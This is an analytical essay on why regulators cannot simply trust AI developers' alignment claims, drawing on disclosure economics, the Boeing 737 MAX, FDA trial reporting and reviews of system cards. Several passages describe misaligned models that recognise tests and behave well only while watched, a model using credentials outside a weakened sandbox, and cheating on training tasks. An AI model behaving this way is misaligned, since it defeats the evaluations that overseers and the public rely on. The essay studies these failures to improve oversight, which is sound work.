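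Selling shares adds legal pressure to be accurate. A company that offers shares to the US public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue it over important false statements in that document even if nobody meant to deceive them. In an amended filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. METR found that the company's August risk report had understated the speed-up. The filing is some evidence of candor, because a company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to volunteer that it had reached a safety threshold. But investors may also welcome news that a company's AI is accelerating its research, which weakens this evidence.

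The law is also more lenient toward opinions than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can be liable if it leaves out facts that make the opinion misleading. "We believe our model is aligned" is an opinion, so an executive who wrote it without believing it would be taking a serious legal risk. The risk would be much smaller if the executive had talked themselves into believing it and disclosed the main facts behind the belief.

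## Why can a regulator not take the developer's word?

Suppose a regulator decides whether a new AI model can be released, and wants to approve aligned models and block misaligned ones. The developer knows more about the model than the regulator does, and earns nothing from it unless the regulator approves it. Economists have studied situations like this since the 1970s, usually with used cars, job applicants or salesmen as examples. How much the regulator can learn depends on whether the developer can say anything it likes, hide evidence but not fake it, or choose the tests.

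### Talk that costs nothing

A claim is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it's true or false, and the listener can't check it. Such a claim can still be worth hearing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company with two jobs to fill, one suited to a person of high ability and the other to a person of low ability. If an applicant would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

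A developer's executives may believe that releasing a misaligned model would ruin the company. They would then want the regulator to block such a model, so the regulator could trust them to report what they believe about it. But they may instead want to release the model even if it is misaligned, and then they will call it aligned whatever they believe. The earlier illustration, in which developers announced confidence in 90% of misaligned models, is close to this second case.

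Most real conflicts of interest are partial, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what happens in such cases. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the number. The regulator decides how widely people may use the model, also from 0 to 100, and wants that number to match the safety number. The developer always wants it to be 10 points higher. The regulator can't rely on exact claims, because the developer would add 10 to the true number, the regulator would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add 20.

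Vague claims can survive, though. Suppose developers say only "weak" or "strong", with the line between them at 30. On hearing "weak", the regulator chooses 15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "strong" it chooses 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like 40, which is as far from 15 as from 65, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers below the line prefer 15 and those above it prefer 65, so they all tell the truth. The largest number of labels $N$ that can work in this example depends on the gap $b$ between what the two sides want:

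$$2N(N-1)\,b<100$$

A gap of 10 points allows two labels, and a gap of 1 point allows seven. At 25 points or more, every developer uses the same label, so the regulator learns nothing from it.

People are probably more honest than game theory suggests. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than the theory says they should. False claims can also bring penalties, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies speakers whose penalty grows the further they stray from the truth. A developer is in roughly that position under securities law when it states facts to investors, though much less so when it gives a sincere opinion.

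### What happens to careful developers

If a regulator learns nothing from developers' claims, it has to treat all developers alike. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how badly sellers of good products can fare when buyers can't tell which products are good. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owners know which cars are good. At a price of $1,000, the owners of the better half keep their cars. The rest are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

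AI developers can face a problem similar to the one in Akerlof's used-car market. A regulator that can't tell models apart, thinks the average one is 50% likely to be aligned, and requires 80% for approval will block them all, including one that deserved 95%. If it approves them all instead, careless developers get the same license for less work. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by a group's average, the rewards for quality go mostly to the group. If one of ten developers raises its model from 50% to 90%, the average rises by only 4 points, and its nine rivals share the benefit. An owner in Akerlof's market can only take a good car off sale, but a developer can also make its next model less carefully.

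Akerlof also lists institutions that help, among them licensing, brand names and guarantees. A brand lets customers retaliate for a disappointing product by not buying it again. He suggests this is why restaurant chains cluster along highways, where travelers don't know the local places. But misalignment may take far longer to show than the quality of a hamburger, which a traveler can judge within minutes.

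Guarantees are more promising. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers products whose quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see, such as cars. A seller who offers a full warranty doesn't need to convince anyone that the car is well built. Buyers can also be suspicious of a seller who offers less, because a partial warranty is most attractive to sellers who expect breakdowns. A developer could likewise promise to pay for any harm its model causes. This would be useful for everyday damage, such as a deleted database. It would do much less for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, because a promise the developer couldn't keep is no more credible than an unbacked assurance.

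### Evidence that a developer can hide but not fake

A regulator can check some of a developer's claims more easily than others. Anyone with a scale can test a jeweler's claim about a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is harder to test, as Grossman says, partly because nobody knows what "best" means. OpenAI's description of Astra as the most aligned model in the world has the same problem. The company's count of serious flags in replayed coding tasks is easier to check, like the diamond's weight, if the regulator can see the files.

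Suppose the law punishes developers for falsifying evidence but lets them keep quiet. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981, *Good News and Bad News*) concluded that in such cases a buyer should assume the worst that the seller's statement allows. Milgrom had regulated firms in mind as well as salesmen. Grossman's example is a sealed box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

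The same reasoning applies to evidence of alignment. Take four developers whose evidence supports a 95%, 80%, 50% or 20% chance that their model is aligned. Each wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. The regulator knows the four figures but not which developer has which, so at first it treats a silent developer as average, at 61%. That is unfair to the developer with the best evidence, which therefore discloses it. The average of those still silent then falls, and the next developer has a reason to speak up:

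| Evidence of the developers still silent | What the regulator infers from silence | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80%, 50%, 20% | 61% | The developer at 95% |
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 50% | The developer at 80% |
| 50%, 20% | 35% | The developer at 50% |
| 20% | 20% | Nobody needs to |

Let $q_i$ be the probability of alignment that developer $i$'s evidence supports, and $r_i$ the regulator's estimate after hearing from that developer. No developer accepts $r_i<q_i$, because it could disclose everything and get $q_i$. A regulator that reasons correctly is right on average, so the $r_i$ and the $q_i$ have the same average. Since no estimate is too low, none can be too high either, and $r_i=q_i$ for every developer. Economists call this result unraveling, and the proof is Milgrom's.

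If this worked in practice, a regulator wouldn't have to require disclosure. It could rely on a law against lying and assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent. Grossman shows that the result holds even for a monopolist with no track record, so it doesn't depend on competition between developers. If the regulator only approves or blocks, with a threshold of 80%, the two weakest developers may not bother to disclose, but it would have blocked them anyway.

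### Why silence stays ambiguous

Unraveling stops early if disclosure does developers enough harm. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if releasing it could change the firm's future earnings. A developer's test results may be proprietary if they reveal how it trained the model or show attackers where the model is weak. Suppose disclosure hurts each of the four developers as much as a 20-point drop in the regulator's estimate. The developers at 95% and 80% still disclose. The developer at 50% would get the equivalent of 30% by disclosing, but 35% by staying silent alongside the developer at 20%. So it stays silent, and the regulator can't tell the two apart.

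This is a better excuse for withholding evidence from the public than from a regulator, who can read it in confidence. A developer might still worry about leaks, but would struggle to argue that a confidential reading would do as much harm as publication.

Doubt about whether the evidence exists is a more serious problem. Milgrom acknowledges that his result relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye wanted to explain why managers withhold information that isn't proprietary. One possible reason is that shareholders can't be sure the managers have any.

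Suppose half of all developers have never run an informative test, and that their models are no better or worse than other people's. The other half have evidence, divided equally among the same four levels, and disclosure is free again. Developers at 95% and 80% disclose. Those at 50% and 20% keep quiet and pass for developers that have nothing to show. Out of every eight developers, six are then silent: four without evidence, one at 50% and one at 20%. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is

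$$\frac{4\times 61.25+50+20}{6}=52.5,$$

or 52.5%. A developer whose own evidence says 20% is now getting away with 52.5%, without having told a lie.

The regulator has too little confidence in the models of honest developers without evidence, giving them 52.5% when they deserve 61% on average. Developers that test in private and publish only good results get an average of 70%. It is reasonable to doubt whether a developer has evidence about alignment, because good tests for hidden misalignment are scarce. A developer that says it has no informative result may well be telling the truth, which makes the same claim believable from a developer that is hiding a bad result.

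A developer with many test results can also mislead a regulator by reporting only the favorable ones. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts about a product, and finds that the seller will report the most favorable ones. Suppose a misaligned model has an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It has a 12.5% chance of passing three tests that the regulator named beforehand, but about a 95% chance of passing at least three of the ten, which would give the developer three passes to report. Milgrom's buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many facts there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one he was told. A regulator that has heard of only three tests can't make that correction.

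### Choosing the test

Even if the developer must announce each test before running it and report the full result, it can still gain by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows the same effect using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor ran perfect investigations, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less discriminating investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still convicts all 60 because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which just meets her standard.

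Now take the regulator that starts at 50% and approves at 80%. The developer proposes a test that every aligned model passes, along with a quarter of misaligned ones. When a model passes, the regulator's estimate rises to

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.25}=0.8,$$

which is just enough. The chance of approval is 0.5 + 0.125, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for a test that caught every misaligned model. One approved model in five is misaligned, although nobody has falsified or hidden a result. If the test were any easier, a pass would leave the regulator below 80% and it would approve nothing, so this is as far as the developer can go.

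All the benefit of this test goes to the developers and none to the regulator. By approving at 80%, the regulator treats the harm from one misaligned release as equal to the good from four aligned ones. For every 1,000 models that developers submit, it approves 500 aligned ones and 125 misaligned ones. The harm from the 125 cancels the good from the 500, so the regulator would have done equally well by blocking every model.

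An easy test doesn't have to look deceptive. A developer could test its model only on short tasks, or only on situations like those in its training, and either choice could be a sensible way to save money.

### Who should pick the tests?

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to pick the tests. It would choose one that catches every misaligned model, if such a test exists, and keep the details secret so the developer couldn't train the model to pass. But the regulator would need enough skill to design good tests, and the developer usually knows more about where its model is weak, so the regulator could ask the developer to propose tests and then add to them or make them harder.

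Another remedy is to register tests in advance. The developer would file a list of the tests, the version of the model, the number of runs and the passing score, and would then have to report everything on the list. Medical journals require clinical trials to be registered in advance, partly because drug companies had left unfavorable trials unpublished. Registration would stop a developer from running ten tests and reporting only three. It would also stop a developer that reported nothing from claiming that it had never planned a test.

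Registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as an example of a setting that fits their theory, since the company still designs the trial. The regulator therefore also needs the power to reject a weak design before testing starts. Registration is probably also easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly rehearse a trial with thousands of patients, but a developer can often run a test on its own computers overnight, see whether the model passes, and register the test in the morning. Tests that the developer has never seen are much harder to rehearse.

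The regulator could also require more than 80% confidence that a model is aligned. If it insisted on 95%, the developer would have to propose a test that only about 5% of misaligned models pass, and only one approved model in 20 would be misaligned. But this threshold is hard to stick to. When a useful model arrives with evidence that supports 85% confidence, the regulator would rather approve it than block it, and developers who expect it to give in will keep proposing easy tests.

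A regulator can also learn something about a developer's private confidence from which tests the developer agrees to, even if it ignores everything the developer says. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies persuasion between people who start with different beliefs, as a developer and a regulator usually do. Suppose the regulator offers to replace the easy test with one that passes every aligned model and no misaligned ones. A developer that privately puts its model at 50% would expect its chance of approval to fall from 62.5% to 50%. One that is 95% confident would expect a fall from about 96% to 95%, and has little reason to object. An overconfident developer would agree as well, but its model would then fail the test if it were misaligned. Real tests give a weaker signal because a hard test will also fail some aligned models, so a confident developer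 may object too.

### When the developer doesn't know either

In all of these arguments the developer either knows the truth or can pay for a test that reveals it. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) relaxes this assumption a little by changing Crawford and Sobel's set-up so that the expert starts out ignorant. An investment banker, for example, has little idea what a company is worth until she pays a team to find out. A developer, by contrast, could spend ten times as much on testing as it does now and might still not know whether its model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

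A sincerely mistaken developer is neither lying nor bullshitting. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) describes a liar as someone who knows the truth and deliberately conceals it, and distinguishes this from bullshit, which philosophers usually define as talk by someone who doesn't care what the truth is. Penalties for dishonesty therefore won't correct the developer's mistake. Unraveling won't either, because at best it gives the regulator the developer's own evidence.

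Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory can accommodate this, but only by redefining "the truth", as they suggest, as whatever the most informative available test would show. An aligned model is then one that would pass the best available test, and the regulator is only trying to find out whether it would. This leaves open how strongly passing that test indicates actual alignment, and the developer may know as little about that as the regulator does.

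Suppose the regulator designs its own test and keeps it secret, and the test catches every misaligned model that behaves as it normally would. If a quarter of misaligned models recognize that they are being tested and behave well until the test ends, they will pass, along with all the aligned models. These pass rates are the same as in the developer's easy test, so one in five approved models is again misaligned.

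## What happened when aircraft makers and drug companies vouched for their own products?

Aircraft makers and drug companies know far more about their products than the agencies that approve them, much as AI developers do compared with outsiders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this by authorizing some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead requires drug companies to file their plans and raw data, and then does its own analysis.

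### How Boeing's employees approve Boeing's aircraft

The FAA must approve the design of every new US-built aircraft. It has a limited staff, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. It has done so for more than 50 years, and set up the current program in 2005. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, gives a detailed account. In outline, the program works like this:

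1. The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, and the FAA authorizes them to act on its behalf.
2. The manufacturer proposes certification plans, each covering the tests and analyses for one part of the aircraft. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses. For a delegated plan, the authorized employees then decide whether the results meet the rules.
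4. The FAA reviews the riskier parts of their work and, if satisfied, approves the design.
5. Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before delivery, and the manufacturer's unit can issue that too if the FAA allows it.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation on this scale was not unusual. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

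The authorized employees act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both times, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on the two planes.

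Aviation rules sort failures by how bad their effects would be, and require the worse ones to be rarer. Roughly speaking, a "major" failure may happen once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only once in a billion. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. One sensor is then good enough if its failure would be major. If its failure would be catastrophic, the aircraft needs a second, independent sensor to check the first, since both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours:

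$$10^{-5}\times 10^{-5}=10^{-10}$$

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, on the assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds. But in November 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

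Boeing told the FAA about its MCAS software but said little about it. At a technical briefing in May 2012, only two lines in 482 slides mentioned it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the FAA's authorized representatives at Boeing agreed. More training could have been expensive for Boeing. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots switching from the previous model.

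In March 2016 Boeing made the 737 Max's MCAS software much more powerful, letting it act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. It filed no documents with the FAA describing the change, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed had not heard that the software was now more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about the change.

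The FAA had also reserved for itself the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals. In December 2016 it accepted the first analysis and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version.

Boeing maintains that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with each other, so nobody there could easily understand it as a whole.

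The FAA's certification engineers had never heard of the change, so they had no reason to notice that a document about it was missing and could not apply the principle from disclosure theory that a regulator should be suspicious of silence.

### What the inquiries found and what has changed

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA had misunderstood MCAS, and it did not have a complete picture of Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the delegation program did not make Boeing's authorized employees independent enough.

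In their report, the House committee's Democrats blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and said the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their leaders had already said, in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing needed to re-evaluate. The two sides disagreed about blame more than about the facts. If everyone followed the process and two of the aircraft still crashed, enforcing the same process more strictly would not have been enough.

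Boeing's authorized employees had the expertise that delegation is meant to draw on. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. These were the right questions, and an outsider might not have thought of them, but the employees who asked them raised their concerns only inside the company.

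Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. Before delegating approval of a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. The first two rules would have covered the main things the FAA missed about MCAS.

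A regulator that does the work itself can still be influenced by the company. When Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, HSToday reported that the FAA itself judged whether the changes met the rules. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Boeing has since regained much of its authority. The FAA had stopped it from certifying finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) found that the two had reported similar production quality, and let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20, 2026. Alternating weeks is a good way to check Boeing's inspectors, because lenient ones would probably have reported fewer problems than the FAA did, but it can't reveal faults that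 both sets of inspectors miss. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could do something similar by separately grading the same transcripts of a model's behavior.

As Airways pointed out, the July decision covers individual aircraft, not the approval of designs. The FAA has become much more cautious about approving designs. In August 2026 it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical features. But it has been easing its limits on production. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing may now build 47 MAX jets a month, up from the 38 that the FAA allowed after a panel flew off one in midair in January 2024.

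### Drug trials as filed and as published

A drug company also designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own product. But it has to send the FDA a plan for each trial in advance that specifies the main outcome it will measure and how it will analyze the results. When it applies for approval, it must report the trials with bad results as well as those with good ones, and hand over the data on individual patients. FDA statisticians then redo the analysis according to the original plan, so the company can't quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best.

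Medical journals have no such powers, and the difference shows how much they matter. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues compared the two in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the medical literature:

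| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journals presented as positive | Journals presented as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% of them had succeeded, but the FDA judged 51% of all the trials successful. The journals also made the drugs look about 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and his colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so the literature misled doctors more about how well the drugs worked than about whether they worked.

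Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not been clearly positive. If a trial went unpublished, its results were therefore very probably disappointing, as the theory of disclosure predicts. But doctors couldn't draw that inference, because only someone with the FDA's list knew which trials were missing. Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit these trials or the journals had rejected them.

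Reporting has since improved. In 2022, Turner and other colleagues followed up with a study of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had published all 15 positive trials and accurately reported seven of the other 15, a much larger share than before. By then many journals required trials to be registered in advance, and US law required companies to post many results online, though the study can't show that these rules caused the improvement.

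AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA's list. A reader of OpenAI's system card for Astra can't tell which tests it leaves out.

### A car that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in a laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could meet it there. California's regulator investigated, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted that its software used clues such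 as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official test, and fully ran the emissions controls only during one. The outsiders succeeded because they could get hold of the cars, drive them in conditions the software treated as normal use, and measure something that had a legal limit. Outsiders can pay for access to an AI model, but a model that has learned to recognize tests may pick up on clues that nobody has thought to remove, and no law sets a limit for misalignment.

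### How well does the comparison fit AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the most capable AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or used. He proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and the government could block or withdraw a model. Brundage and colleagues also draw on other industries, arguing that the record of companies "checking their own homework" gives outsiders good reason to be skeptical.

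Amodei's proposal differs from the FAA's practice because it would give the testing to a government agency or to private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. A regulator that copied the FAA as it operated in 2016 would let the developer's own staff approve most of the work on their model.

The comparison with AI developers is most convincing on incentives. Boeing's employees played down MCAS to save money on training, and drug companies tended not to publish trials with disappointing results. Neither required anyone to invent data. AI developers have similar reasons to play down bad results, and may have more freedom to do so because they have to file less with regulators.

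The comparison with aircraft and drugs is weaker on what a regulator could do with the evidence. The FAA can count crashes per flight hour, and a drug trial can count deaths. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem, though the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. There is no agreed way to make such an estimate for alignment. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misalignment about once in every 1,600 coding tasks, but OpenAI decided what counted as serious, and a coding task is not a standard unit of exposure like a flight hour.

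Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone, even with a good measure. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate $p$ is below the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{or}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a given side effect therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. This is one reason drugs sometimes turn out to be dangerous after approval. Boeing would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by flying alone that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this by reasoning from parts whose failure rates they know, as with the two sensors, but an AI model has no such parts. After a million clean tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, and that assumes the model behaves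 in tests as it does in use.

Approved drugs and aircraft also change slowly. A pill has the same chemical composition years later, and a manufacturer needs fresh approval to alter an aircraft's design. Developers can retrain a model or change the software around it at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Apollo had three days to test Astra, while the FAA took almost a decade over the MAX-7. An AI regulator working at the FAA's pace would approve models that were long out of date. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the MAX was the 12th variant of a design from 1967, and Boeing strengthened MCAS late in the approval process. Both industries would benefit from a rule that a significant change cancels the earlier safety analysis until somebody redoes it.

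Delegation also has serious defenders. Aviation authorities around the world use it because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could. While delegation was in use, the rate of passenger deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before the Lion Air crash. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when US commercial traffic exceeded 10 million flights a year. The argument from expertise is probably even stronger for AI, because few governments employ many people who could assess a frontier model.

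The safety record is weaker support for delegation than it seems. It covers only US airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had approved. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit for the record. And failures in aviation are hard to hide. Crashes are public, independent investigators recover the flight recorders, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. Delegating to an AI developer's staff is therefore safest for claims that would soon be publicly exposed if false, such as how often a model deletes the wrong file, and riskiest for claims about how the model behaves when unmonitored.

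## How much of a published alignment assessment can a reader check?

Most outsiders who want to know how a model behaves when nobody is watching have to rely mostly on its system card. Some system cards are more than 200 pages long. A careful reader can learn a lot from them but can repeat only a small part of the work they describe.

Take Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use a version of the same model called Fable 5.2. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organizations have to apply for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card section by section. Its alignment section covers more than a dozen kinds of evidence, including these:

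| Evidence | What Anthropic had | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks during training | Records of the training | Nothing without the records |
| Behavior during pilot use | Records of early use | Compare it with their own experience after release |
| Automated audit, in which AI systems stage situations and grade the responses | The scenarios, the transcripts and the grader | Run a similar audit on Fable 5.2 with other scenarios |
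| Attempts to get out of a sandbox | The sandbox and the tasks | Build a similar sandbox |
| Readings of the model's internal activity | The weights | Nothing without the weights |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | The institute's results | Read what the institute publishes itself |

A test can be hard to check even if it looks easy to copy. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). An outsider could build a sandbox with similar weaknesses and test Fable 5.2 in it. But if the result were 10%, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had made a mistake or the two sandboxes differed. The outsider would need Anthropic's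 own scenarios to find out.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was still "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, and he thinks the company's risk ratings mostly lead to good decisions, though he describes them as ultimately "a function of vibes". A reader can question how Anthropic got from the test results to "low", but can't redo that step because no formula connects the two.

### How many claims can outsiders verify?

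In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chaudhury tried to measure how common this problem is by checking whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only what the creator had released with each claim. Using a six-field rubric for reproducibility, Chaudhury found 21% of the claims, or about 13, directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the materials used in the test. OpenAI's slogan about GPT-6 Astra is an example of ambiguous wording, and the company's replayed coding tasks are an example of missing access.

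Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. The sample is small, and it mixes claims about safety with claims about performance and reliability, so the figure for alignment alone could be higher or lower. The figure also covers only whether claims can be verified, so some of the 13 verifiable claims could be false and most of the other 48 could be true.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks at fewer documents much more closely. It compares the sections on dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology in the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need in order to interpret such tests. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could object before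 the scores became final. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it had got the model to perform at its best, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Missing context can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, having asked the models to pick a single right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later found a gap between the models when it had them pick out every right answer, a much harder task. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored the experts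 on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued more broadly in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies reported strong results on tests of dangerous abilities and then declared their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI, for example, didn't explain why it thought o3 lacked dangerous abilities even though the model had matched or beaten experts on three of four biology tests. He also thought companies' tests often failed to bring out their models' full abilities. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with more care, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

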